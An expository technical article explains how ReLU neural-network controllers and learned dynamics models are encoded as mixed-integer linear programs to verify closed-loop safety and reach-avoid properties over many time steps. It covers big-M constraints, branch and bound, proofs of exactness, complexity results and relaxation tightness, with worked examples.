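# Mixed-integer linear programming encodings of ReLU controllers and learned dynamics over many time steps

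## Background: the closed loop, the ReLU and the mixed-integer program

A feedback controller measures the state of a system, chooses an action, and measures again. In many modern designs a neural network makes the choice, and a second neural network, which engineers have trained on data, predicts how the system will respond. Write x for the current state (a list of numbers, such as an angle and a speed) and u for the action. The controller network π maps the state to an action, and the dynamics network f maps the state and the action to a predicted next state x⁺:

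u = π(x),  x⁺ = f(x, u).

The two equations form a closed loop. The function f imitates a real system, which engineers call the plant. Running the loop for T steps from a starting state x₀ gives a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T, where T is called the horizon.

Both networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their only nonlinear part. A ReLU computes max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. The last layer usually returns its weighted sums without applying a ReLU. Having no other nonlinearity lets an analyst write the whole loop as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which powerful commercial solvers exist.

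One example is the pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, which Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues study in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018). Its state consists of an angle and an angular velocity. The action is a torque between −2 and 2, and each step lasts a twentieth of a second. Their controller has no memory, so only the state carries over from one step to the next.

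### Why engineers learn the dynamics

Often nobody has the equations of the plant. Wu, Say and Sanner (2019), in *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models*, give the example of water reservoirs, where evaporation depends in a complicated way on volume, the shape of the basin and the weather. In heating systems, an engineer cannot tell from architectural drawings how heat passes between rooms. But sensors in such places record many states, actions and next states, and an engineer can fit f to these records by minimising its squared prediction error.

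The pendulum's equations of motion, by contrast, are well known, but they contain a sine, which no finite set of linear constraints reproduces exactly. Akintunde and colleagues therefore trained ReLU networks to approximate the sine and the cosine and combined their outputs linearly. In both cases, f has some model error, meaning a difference between its prediction and the plant's actual next state, and an exact encoding of f includes that error.

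*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of linear optimisation applied to neural networks, separates problems where the network is itself the object of interest from problems where it stands in for an unknown function. The closed loop has one network of each kind, since the controller network is the function that will run on the machine and the dynamics network is a proxy for the unknown dynamics.

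### Two questions about the loop

In verification, an analyst checks whether any state in a fixed starting set leads to a violation within T steps. The requirement is commonly a reach-avoid property, meaning that every trajectory must enter a goal set by step T and never enter an unsafe set. Since π determines every action, only the starting state x₀ can be chosen freely.

Akintunde and colleagues asked a one-step question of this kind about their pendulum. They took states in which it leans left and is already moving further left, and searched for a start from which its angular velocity would reach −0.20 or below at the next step. The solver found one at an angular velocity of −0.165, where the controller applied a torque of −0.018, a slight push in the wrong direction, and the velocity went to −0.200. For the mirror-image question, with the pendulum leaning right, the solver proved that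 no such start existed. The program had 975 variables, 246 of them binary, and took about 50 milliseconds to solve. Simulated runs might, with some luck, have found the first result, but they could not have proved the second, because the starting set contains infinitely many states.

Model predictive control (MPC) does not use a controller network. Sensors supply the current state, the actions u₀, …, u_{T−1} are free variables, and the solver searches for the sequence with the best predicted score. The operator applies the first action, measures the new state and solves again. *Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models*, by Say, Wu and colleagues, describes a similar planner. In its reservoir problem, the objective penalises deviation from a desired water level, with a steep extra penalty for leaving a safe range, and a linear constraint prevents the planner from releasing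 more water than a reservoir holds. The planner re-optimises over the remaining steps, so its horizon shrinks as the task proceeds, whereas MPC usually keeps the horizon at a constant length.

A solver must rule out every alternative before it can return "safe", but an operator can use a good plan it finds partway through the search.

### Mixed-integer linear programs

A linear program is the problem of choosing real numbers so as to minimise or maximise a linear function of them, subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also restricts some of the variables to whole numbers. For ReLU networks these integer variables take only the values 0 and 1, and the general form is

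minimise cᵀv + dᵀδ  subject to  Av + Bδ ≤ b,  v real,  every entry of δ in {0, 1}.

An analyst who only wants to know whether a violating trajectory exists can set the objective to zero. The solver then checks only whether the constraints have a solution.

Binary variables suit ReLU networks because each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, each layer is affine, and so is the whole network. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, though some patterns never occur. Huchette and colleagues show a layer of three ReLUs on two inputs in which only seven of the eight patterns appear. Checking every pattern individually is impractical for networks of useful size. A MILP avoids listing them by using one binary variable for each ReLU, and the solver searches through the patterns.

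### Encoding one ReLU

A single ReLU unit computes y = max(0, a), where a is assumed to lie between known pre-activation bounds L ≤ a ≤ U, with L < 0 < U. The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a hold whether the unit is active or inactive, and they keep y from being too small. The program also needs upper limits on y, which are y ≤ a when the unit is active and y ≤ 0 when it is inactive. Each upper limit must not apply in the other phase.

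A binary variable δ does the switching, with δ = 1 for active and δ = 0 for inactive. In the inactive phase y is 0 while a may fall as low as L, so the inequality y ≤ a becomes harmless once its right-hand side has grown by −L. In the active phase y may rise as high as U, so y ≤ 0 needs an extra U. The complete encoding is therefore

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ a − L(1 − δ)
- y ≤ Uδ
- δ in {0, 1}.

Checking both values of δ confirms this. If δ = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ a, which together with y ≥ a forces y = a. The first line then requires a ≥ 0, and the fourth, y ≤ U, holds because a ≤ U. If δ = 0, the fourth line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second line then requires a ≤ 0, and the third, 0 ≤ a − L, holds because a ≥ L. At a = 0 both values of δ are feasible, and both give y = 0. So for every a in the interval, the constraints allow only y = max(0, a).

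The last two inequalities are called big-M constraints because older formulations used one large constant M in place of both −L and U. The constants must be valid bounds on the unit's input. Suppose someone sets U = 1 for a unit whose input can reach 2. When the input is 2, setting δ = 1 requires both y = 2 and y ≤ 1, which is impossible. The solver therefore excludes, without warning, every trajectory that drives the input above 1, and it may report an unsafe loop as safe. Bounds that are too loose don't affect correctness, but they slow the search by weakening the relaxation described below.

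Some units need no binary variable. If L ≥ 0, the unit is active for every input under consideration, and the equation y = a replaces all five lines. If U ≤ 0, the equation is y = 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call these units stably active and stably inactive, and call the rest unstable. For example, if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the sum a = 2p − q + 1.5 is at least 0.5, so the unit is stably active. A wider range for q could make the same unit unstable, so stability depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Tjeng and colleagues handled image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, and they credit much of this to the large share of units they could prove stable over small input regions.

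To encode a whole network, the analyst writes these constraints for every unit and uses the output variables of each layer in the weighted sums of the next. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) shows that two ReLUs in sequence clip a number exactly to an interval, so the encoding can also include limits on the action, such as the pendulum's torque limit. The paper also proves that the composition of two functions with such encodings has one too, so the analyst can join π to f, and one time step to the next.

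### How a solver searches

Solvers attack a MILP by branch and bound, and a toy problem small enough to do by hand shows how. Let x lie between −2 and 2, and let

g(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. Suppose g is a predicted state and any value above 1.2 is unsafe. The input to the first ReLU has bounds −2 and 2, and the input to the second has bounds −3 and 1. Both ReLUs are unstable, so the program has two binary variables, δ₁ and δ₂.

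The solver begins with the linear relaxation, in which each binary variable may take any value from 0 to 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly, but the relaxed constraints allow outputs that no ReLU produces. At x = 1, setting δ₁ = 3/4 lets the first unit return 1.5 where the true output is 1, so the relaxed maximum of g is 1.5. This maximum, called the root bound, proves that g never exceeds 1.5 but does not rule out a value above 1.2.

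So the solver branches, fixing δ₁ first at 0 and then at 1, and solves a relaxation for each. With δ₁ = 0, x cannot be positive and g is at most 0. With δ₁ = 1, the first unit must return exactly x, and the maximum of g is 1, at x = 1. Either value of δ₂ satisfies the constraints there, so this point is also a solution of the original program. Solving three linear programs has therefore proved that the maximum is 1 and that no violation exists.

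The solver handles larger problems the same way, with more branches. It keeps the best feasible solution found so far and discards any branch whose relaxation cannot beat it. The optimality gap is the difference between that solution's objective value and the best bound proved for the branches still open. If the solver in the toy problem had stopped at the root, knowing only the point x = 0.5, where g is 0.5, the gap would have been 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. When the gap is zero, the solution is optimal. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each additional unstable ReLU, so the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the size of the networks.

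Verification rarely needs the gap to close completely. Huchette and colleagues point out that a verifier can stop as soon as it has determined the sign of the optimum; in the toy problem, any bound below 1.2 is enough. If time runs out before then, verification gives no verdict, but MPC can still use the best plan found, and the gap limits how much better another plan could score on the learned model.

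### Origins

Control engineers were using this machinery well before anyone applied it to trained networks. Bemporad and Morari (1999), in *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints*, introduced mixed logical dynamical systems, which combine linear equations of motion with linear inequalities over real and integer variables. In the notation of Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, such a system has the form

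x⁺ = Ax + B₁u + B₂δ + B₃z,  E₁x + E₂u + E₃δ + E₄z ≤ g₅,

where z holds auxiliary real variables and δ auxiliary binary ones. A ReLU dynamics network has the same shape, apart from constant terms: z collects the outputs of the units and δ records which of them are active. Both questions about the loop were on the table by then as well. In a conference paper of the same year, Bemporad, Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues (1999) formulated verification tests for these systems as MILPs and proposed control over a moving horizon, with a mixed-integer program (a quadratic one) to solve at each step.

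Several encodings of trained ReLU networks appeared in 2017. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) set out to find the largest input disturbance that a classifier tolerates. They gave each unit its own constant M, computed from the range of its inputs, and dropped the binary variable wherever the sign of a was certain. Their encoding has six inequalities per unit, two of which follow from the other four. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) used four inequalities per unit, with a single "sufficiently large" M and the opposite convention for δ. They stated as a theorem that a network can produce an output in a given set exactly when the program has a solution. They also added small slack terms between the layers and minimised their sum, because solvers compute with rounded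 numbers.

Lomuscio and Maganti tried the method on a controller that balances a pole on a cart. One of their checks covered all states with the cart near the middle of its track and moving slowly, and the pole leaning four to five degrees to the right. The solver established that in every such state, the network's predicted reward is at least 100 units higher for a push to the right than for a push to the left. The check did not include a model of the cart, so it could not show whether the pole stays up.

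At IJCAI that year, Say and colleagues encoded the other half of the loop, a dynamics network whose actions were free variables rather than the outputs of a controller network. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues encoded both halves in one program, with a ReLU controller and a ReLU model of its environment. They knew of no earlier tool that could verify such a loop over several steps.

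## Proofs that the full-horizon encoding is exact

Akintunde and colleagues started from a program for one time step. Its controller network constraints relate the action to the state, and its dynamics network constraints relate the next state to the current state and action. Two more groups of linear constraints describe the starting set and a target set. The target is usually the set of unsafe states, so any solution of the program describes a safety violation.

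### Copying the networks for every step

For a horizon of T steps, the analyst copies the constraints of both networks T times. Every copy keeps the trained weights but has its own variables for the state, the action, the ReLU outputs and the binaries. Let C_π(x, u) stand for the controller's constraints and C_f(x, u, x⁺) for those of the dynamics network. The full-horizon encoding is then

- x₀ in the starting set
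- C_π(x_t, u_t) for t = 0, …, T − 1
- C_f(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) for t = 0, …, T − 1
- x_T in the target set.

Consecutive copies share only the state x_{t+1}, which is the output of step t and the input of step t + 1. Each step needs its own state variable. If all the copies shared one, the constraints would require x = f(x, π(x)), and the solver would find only fixed points of the closed loop.

If the controller has N_π ReLUs and the dynamics network has N_f, the T-step program needs at most T(N_π + N_f) binary variables, and fewer when the pre-activation bounds show that some units are stable. For the pendulum, each step adds 246 binaries, about 727 continuous variables and 1,214 constraints, so an eight-step program had nearly 2,000 binaries. The program's size grows linearly with T, but the number of possible activation patterns can grow exponentially, and the solve time rose from 0.06 seconds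 for one step to more than a minute for eight.

To check whether the controller can output a given action after T steps, the analyst adds one more copy of the controller at the end of the encoding and places the target constraints on that copy's output instead of on the state.

### The theorem and its proof

Akintunde and colleagues proved that the program has a solution if and only if some state in the starting set leads the loop into the target set after exactly T steps.

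One direction of the proof shows that if a starting state leads to the target set after T steps, the program has a solution. We run both networks from that state for T steps and assign the values they compute to the program's continuous variables. We set each binary to 1 if the input to its ReLU was positive and to 0 otherwise. Every ReLU constraint then holds, the states match from step to step, and the last state lies in the target set.

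The other direction shows that every solution describes a real run of the two networks. The inputs to the first layer of the first controller copy are the entries of x₀, and the constraints on a ReLU with input a allow only the output max(0, a). The layer's variables therefore equal the values the network would compute. This makes the next layer's inputs correct, so the same argument applies to each later layer, through both networks to x₁. Repeating it for each step shows that x_T is the state the loop reaches from x₀.

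The two directions depend differently on the bounds L and U. A wrong bound can remove a true trajectory from the program, but it cannot add a false one, because the constraints still allow no output other than max(0, a). A reported violation is therefore real even if the bounds are wrong, and anyone can confirm it by running the networks from the reported x₀. The verdict "no violation exists" can be trusted only if the bounds in every copy cover all the states the loop can reach at that step. The starting set directly gives the range of states only for the first copy.

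The big-M encoding requires finite bounds, so it may be impossible to write down if the starting set is unbounded. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that suitable constants are guaranteed in general only if the specification bounds every input.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers round. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledged that rounding could in theory produce an invalid result, but said they had not seen this happen.

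### A two-step example

A loop with one state variable and one ReLU in each network is small enough to write out. Let

u = −0.5·ReLU(x),  x⁺ = ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5,

with x₀ between −1 and 1. The query is whether x₂ can be 0.3 or more.

For a positive state, the controller subtracts half the state, so x⁺ = 0.5x. Between −0.5 and 0, the controller outputs zero and the state does not change. Below −0.5, the dynamics ReLU is inactive and the next state is −0.5. The exact range of x₁ is therefore [−0.5, 0.5], and that of x₂ is [−0.5, 0.25]. The answer to the query is no, but a solver has to derive it from the constraints.

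The program needs bounds on the four ReLU inputs. The simplest way to compute them is interval arithmetic, which sums the terms' lowest values for the lower bound and their highest values for the upper bound.

| ReLU | Input | Bounds by interval arithmetic | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, step 0 | x₀ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Dynamics, step 0 | x₀ + u₀ + 0.5 | [−1, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
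| Controller, step 1 | x₁ | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Dynamics, step 1 | x₁ + u₁ + 0.5 | [−0.5, 1.5] | [0, 0.75] |

The intervals are too wide because the method pairs x₀ = 1 with u₀ = 0, although the controller would output −0.5 in that state. They are still valid, so the encoding stays exact. Let p_t and q_t be the outputs of the controller ReLU and the dynamics ReLU at step t, with binaries δ_t and γ_t. The constraints for step 0 are

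- −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
- p₀ ≥ 0, p₀ ≥ x₀, p₀ ≤ x₀ + (1 − δ₀), p₀ ≤ δ₀
- u₀ = −0.5p₀
- q₀ ≥ 0, q₀ ≥ x₀ + u₀ + 0.5, q₀ ≤ x₀ + u₀ + 0.5 + (1 − γ₀), q₀ ≤ 1.5γ₀
- x₁ = q₀ − 0.5

and those for step 1 are

- p₁ ≥ 0, p₁ ≥ x₁, p₁ ≤ x₁ + 0.5(1 − δ₁), p₁ ≤ δ₁
- u₁ = −0.5p₁
- q₁ ≥ 0, q₁ ≥ x₁ + u₁ + 0.5, q₁ ≤ x₁ + u₁ + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − γ₁), q₁ ≤ 1.5γ₁
- x₂ = q₁ − 0.5
- x₂ ≥ 0.3.

There are sixteen ways to set the four binaries. Working backwards from the query eliminates all of them:

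1. Since x₂ ≥ 0.3, q₁ is at least 0.8. With γ₁ = 0 it would have to be 0, so γ₁ = 1 and x₁ + u₁ ≥ 0.3.
2. The action u₁ is never positive, so x₁ ≥ 0.3. With δ₁ = 0 the state x₁ could not be positive, so δ₁ = 1. Then u₁ = −0.5x₁, which gives 0.5x₁ ≥ 0.3 and x₁ ≥ 0.6.
3. Now q₀ is at least 1.1, so γ₀ = 1 and x₀ + u₀ ≥ 0.6.
4. The state x₀ must then be positive, so δ₀ = 1 and u₀ = −0.5x₀. This gives 0.5x₀ ≥ 0.6, or x₀ ≥ 1.2.

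But x₀ is at most 1, so the program has no solution. A solver establishes this by branching, because the program's linear relaxation allows x₂ to exceed 0.3.

If the query is x₂ ≥ 0.2 instead, the program has solutions. One starts at x₀ = 0.8, where the controller applies −0.4 and the state moves to 0.4. The controller then applies −0.2, and the state moves to 0.2. All four binaries are 1 in this solution.

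### Encoding a reach-avoid property

The theorem covers only the state after exactly T steps, so it is not yet a safety check. In the example, x₂ cannot reach 0.3, but x₁ can, because the loop goes from 1 to 0.5 in one step. A safety counterexample is a trajectory that enters the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon, so the program has to cover all of those steps.

One way is to solve a separate program for each step t = 1, …, T, with t copies of the networks and the target constraints on x_t. If none has a solution, the loop is safe after every step up to T. The other way is a single program with T copies and a new binary s_t for each step. Setting s_t = 1 switches on the constraints that place x_t in the unsafe set, and the constraint s₁ + … + s_T ≥ 1 makes the solver switch on at least one. In the example, with unsafe set x ≥ 0.3, these constraints are

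- x₁ ≥ 0.3 − 0.8(1 − s₁)
- x₂ ≥ 0.3 − 0.8(1 − s₂)
- s₁ + s₂ ≥ 1.

The constant 0.8 is large enough because neither state can fall below −0.5. A solver would set s₁ = 1 and return some x₀ of 0.6 or more. If the starting set overlaps the unsafe set, as it does here, the analyst must also check step 0.

An aircraft example shows why the intermediate steps matter. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) uses VerticalCAS as the controller, a set of networks that advises a pilot once a second to climb or descend. A state is unsafe if another aircraft is within 100 feet vertically. When the pilot's aircraft starts by descending at 28.5 feet per second, it can be in the unsafe zone at four of the time steps and later leave it, so a query about the final step alone would miss those unsafe states.

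A goal counterexample has to stay outside the goal set at every step. Let the goal be the set of states that satisfy m linear inequalities h_i·x ≤ k_i. Each inequality corresponds to one flat side, or facet, of the set. A state is outside if it breaks at least one of them, and it does not matter which. The program therefore needs a binary g_{i,t} for each facet i and step t:

- h_i·x_t ≥ k_i + ε − M_i(1 − g_{i,t}) for every i and t
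- g_{1,t} + … + g_{m,t} ≥ 1 for every t.

Here M_i is large enough that the inequality imposes no restriction when g_{i,t} = 0, and ε is a small positive margin. The encoding adds m binary variables per step. Unlike the safety check, it cannot be split into one small program per step, because a single trajectory must avoid the goal at every step. Splitting on the choice of facet instead would produce m^T programs.

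Suppose the goal in the worked example is to reach −0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.25 by step 2. The program has a solution with x₀ = −1. The state then goes to −0.5 and stays there forever, because the controller outputs 0 in every negative state and so never pushes the state back up toward the middle.

The margin ε is needed because being outside the goal means h_i·x > k_i, a strict inequality, and a MILP can contain only ≤, ≥ and =. With ε = 0, the program treats the boundary of the goal as outside. If it has no solution, every trajectory reaches the goal, but a solution may be a trajectory that only touches the boundary and therefore satisfies the requirement. With ε > 0, every solution is a true counterexample, but the program excludes trajectories that miss the goal by less than ε. An analyst who wants a proof should therefore use ε = 0 and check whether any counterexample only touches the boundary.

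Akintunde and colleagues used the same kind of margin in 2020 and stated that the method loses completeness as a result. The longer journal article, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), avoids this loss by allowing only strict inequalities in the requirement. The solver searches for the requirement's negation, which then contains only non-strict inequalities.

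Some applications have a weaker requirement, that the system stay safe only until it reaches the goal. A counterexample then either never reaches the goal within T steps, or enters the unsafe set without having been in the goal at that step or any earlier one. Both cases combine the constraints above. The 2021 article by Akintunde and colleagues defines this "bounded until" property along with the plain versions.

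The same article checks both halves of a reach-avoid property on FrozenLake, a toy problem in which a controller network steers an agent across a 3-by-3 grid of ice with two holes. The agent may slip to the left or right of the chosen direction. The solver proved that the agent avoids the holes for up to ten steps. It also found runs in which the agent had not reached the goal after the required number of steps, even though training had directly rewarded the network for reaching it.

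### Clipped actions, skip connections and free actions

Real controllers and dynamics networks have parts beyond plain ReLU layers, and most of them fit into the encoding exactly. The pendulum is a good example. With the constants that Akintunde and colleagues used, its angle θ and angular velocity ω change according to

ω⁺ = ω + 0.75·sin θ + 0.15·clip(u),  θ⁺ = θ + 0.05·ω⁺,

where clip(u) = max(min(u, 2), −2) limits the torque. The two ReLUs in sequence that do the clipping are, in this case,

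r = ReLU(u + 2),  s = ReLU(4 − r),  clip(u) = 2 − s.

For example, a torque command of 5 gives r = 7, s = 0 and a clipped value of 2. A command of −3 gives r = 0, s = 4 and a clipped value of −2. Clipping adds at most two binaries per action variable and step. Without it, the encoding would describe a different loop, in which the controller could apply torques that the motor cannot deliver.

In the pendulum equations, the old velocity appears unchanged on the right-hand side, and only the sine needs a network. Many learned models have the same form, x⁺ = x + g(x, u), where the network g predicts only the change in the state. The added term x is a residual connection. It adds no binary variables, because x_{t+1} = x_t + g(x_t, u_t) is linear once the output of g has its own variables.

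Wu and colleagues connect every layer to the inputs and to all earlier layers. In the mixed-integer program, such a skip connection only adds terms to a weighted sum. Without one, a single ReLU would turn negative values into zero, but Sälzer and Lange show that a pair of ReLUs can pass a number through a layer unchanged, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). This adds up to two binary variables per layer for each number. Wu and colleagues found skip connections critical when training their models. They also found that deeper networks did not always predict better and took much longer to optimise over.

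Training usually also rescales each input by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. This needs no extra constraints either. Wu and colleagues divide each first-layer weight w by σ and subtract μw/σ from the neuron's bias, so the network accepts unscaled inputs.

The dynamics do not have to be a network. Akintunde and colleagues describe a cart on a track of length 10 whose velocity jumps to zero when the cart would otherwise run past either end. No ReLU network can reproduce this jump exactly, because ReLU networks are continuous, but a MILP can represent it with a binary variable for each case. At the exact boundary between two cases, the non-strict inequalities allow both outcomes, so the analyst again has to treat boundary solutions with care.

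To turn the program into model predictive control, the analyst deletes the controller's constraints, fixes x₀ at the measured state and leaves the actions free within their limits. At most T·N_f binaries remain for the networks. The program of Wu and colleagues has this form. It maximizes the sum of the rewards over the horizon, subject to constraints on the actions and states at every step and, if the task has one, a goal constraint on the final state. Nearly the same proof shows that this encoding is exact. Each allowed action sequence corresponds to one predicted trajectory, and every solution of the program contains such a pair. An optimal solution therefore gives a plan with the highest total reward of any allowed plan under the learned model, however inaccurate that model is.

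In the worked example, let x₀ = 1, let each action lie between −0.5 and 0, and minimise |x₂|. The input to the dynamics ReLU now lies between 1 and 1.5 at step 0, and between 0.5 and 1.5 at step 1. Both units are stable, so no binaries remain and the problem is an ordinary linear program with x₂ = 1 + u₀ + u₁. The optimum is u₀ = u₁ = −0.5, which brings the state to 0, while the controller network would leave it at 0.25. Larger problems are rarely this easy, but fixing the initial state still narrows the bounds, at least in the first steps.

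### Complexity for a fixed number of steps

An exact encoding is useful only if a solver can handle it. Akintunde and colleagues proved that deciding whether a system can reach a target set in a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, even for one step. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

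Their certificate is the starting state, which a computer can check by running the loop. To show hardness, they used a reduction from 3-SAT that Katz and colleagues had published in 2017 with Reluplex, a verifier for single ReLU networks. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The reduction represents true by 1 and false by 0. A negation is 1 − x, and the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes

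1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clause values, and the formula is satisfiable if the sum can equal the number of clauses. Akintunde and colleagues placed this network in the controller and chose an environment that simply copies the action into the state.

Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each half of the argument by Katz and colleagues, and the 2018 proof inherits both. A starting state used as a certificate must be short, but it is a list of real numbers, and nobody had shown that a polynomial number of digits is enough. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the problem is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial size, so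 a short starting state does exist.

The gap in the hardness proof concerns inputs between 0 and 1. A network accepts any real number, so the reduction needs a way to exclude 0.3 or 0.7, which are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues used the function ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and required its value to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs near 0 or 1 meet this requirement. But x = 2ε gives 0, and Sälzer and Lange point out that every input from 0 to 1 passes the test. Their replacement is

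ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With it, the reduction is correct and the NP-completeness theorem stands.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. They also prove that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. In a full-horizon encoding, each step adds N_π + N_f ReLUs, so this guarantee weakens as the horizon grows.

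*On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proves that deciding whether a loop can reach a region within T steps is NP-complete even with only two state variables. The loops have the form x⁺ = F(x), where F is continuous and made of finitely many affine pieces, as in any ReLU loop. The proof reduces the subset-sum problem, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total, to this reachability problem. The digits of one state variable record which numbers to pick, and the other variable holds a counter and the running sum. Each step uses up one digit and adds the corresponding number if the digit marks it as picked. Since the starting region contains every possible digit string, searching for a starting state means searching over all subsets.

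A region also contains points that represent no subset, so Bazille and colleagues wrote the digits in base 5 and used only 1 and 4. This leaves gaps between valid points, and they controlled what happens to the points in the gaps. The theorem shows that limiting the state to two dimensions does not rule out hardness in general. It does not show that one particular pair of networks becomes hard as T grows, because their F gains more pieces as the list of numbers gets longer.

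The proofs measure difficulty relative to T, the number of time steps, which suits the full-horizon encoding because it has T copies of the networks. They leave open how hard the problem is relative to the number of digits in T. Checking whether a single known starting state reaches a single target state is much easier, since a computer can simply run the loop.

Proving that a loop is safe is the complement of finding a violation. It is in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate, in this case a trajectory that violates safety. Bazille and colleagues show that the goal question, whether every starting state reaches a given region within T steps, is also coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that some safe loops have no short proof of safety. The branch-and-bound tree that proves a loop safe can be enormous even when the networks are small.

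### Unlimited horizons and branching environments

Operators would often prefer a guarantee for all time, and Akintunde and colleagues give a partial method for obtaining one. It computes the set of states that the loop can reach in at most n steps, then the set for n + 1 steps. If the two sets are equal, later steps add no new states, so a check up to step n covers every horizon. The two-step example passes this test at once because the states reachable in one step fill the interval [−0.5, 0.5] and the second step adds nothing. No state after the start therefore exceeds 0.5. But the method never stops on a loop that starts at 1 and halves its state forever, because that loop reaches a new state at every step.

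In their 2021 article, Akintunde and colleagues prove that whether a loop ever reaches a given set, with no limit on the number of steps, is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for all loops. They build a loop that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The loop's state holds the machine's internal state, the symbol under its reading head, and the tape on each side of the head, with each side written as the digits of one number. Moving the head multiplies one of these numbers by ten, removes its leading digit, and appends a digit to the other. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches a given set could also decide whether any computer program eventually halts, which is impossible.

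Removing the leading digit requires rounding down. A continuous ReLU network cannot round down everywhere, but it only needs to do so on values that encode a tape. The tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so the fraction that remains is always below 0.3, and the network's output can be anything in the gaps where no tape value falls. The proof needs only one starting state, and it still works if either the controller or the environment is linear, but not if both are.

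This result depends on numbers with unlimited digits. Bazille and colleagues also study loops in which every state is rounded down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ after each step. This leaves finitely many states, so the question becomes decidable even with no limit on the number of steps. It is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than the problems in NP.

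Difficulties also arise when the environment can respond to an action in several ways. In the aircraft example, a pilot told not to descend may accelerate at any rate within a range, and Akintunde and colleagues replaced that range with three values. Each state then has three possible successors, so k steps give 3^k possible paths. A proof over these paths does not cover the accelerations between the three values.

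The extra branches add little theoretical difficulty to checking a safety property, which remains coNP-complete. One bad path refutes the property, so one program can encode the choice of successor at each step with a few additional binary variables. The analyst can also write a separate program for each path and solve the programs in parallel, stopping at the first violation.

Requirements that mix "for every response" with "for some response" are harder to check. To refute the requirement that the pilot always has at least one response that avoids a collision, a program has to show that every response fails, so it must contain a copy of the networks for every branch. If each step has b successors, the program's size over k steps can grow like k·b^k. Akintunde and colleagues (2021) prove that checking such mixed properties over a bounded number of steps is PSPACE-hard. Their proof uses formulas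 that alternate between "for every" and "there is", with the environment assigning true or false to one variable at each step. Their best upper bound is coNEXPTIME, in which a violation may need a certificate of exponential length, and they leave the gap between the bounds open.

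## Theory of big-M tightness across layers and steps

Loose constants L and U leave the encoding exact but weaken its linear relaxation, in which they determine how far a ReLU's output can differ from max(0, a).

### The relaxation of one ReLU

Take an unstable ReLU with bounds L < 0 < U and let δ be any number from 0 to 1. The two big-M constraints can be rearranged as

δ ≥ y/U  and  1 − δ ≥ (y − a)/(−L).

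A suitable δ exists exactly when the two right-hand sides add up to at most 1. Multiplying out gives

y ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L).

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, call the result the Planet relaxation. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, it describes a triangle with corners (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The slack, meaning the amount by which the relaxed output can exceed the true one, is the height of the top side above them. It is largest at a = 0, where it equals

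−UL/(U − L).

The largest slack is 0.5 when L = −1 and U = 1, and 50 when L = −100 and U = 100. Widening either bound increases it, but it never exceeds the smaller of U and −L. For example, L = −1 and U = 100 give 0.99, so one bound close to zero keeps the slack small even if the other is loose.

*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) uses an equivalent encoding that shows where the slack comes from. It writes a = y − s, with 0 ≤ y ≤ Uδ and 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − δ). At least one of y and s must be zero when δ is 0 or 1, but both can be positive when δ is fractional, so the solver can add the same amount to each without changing a.

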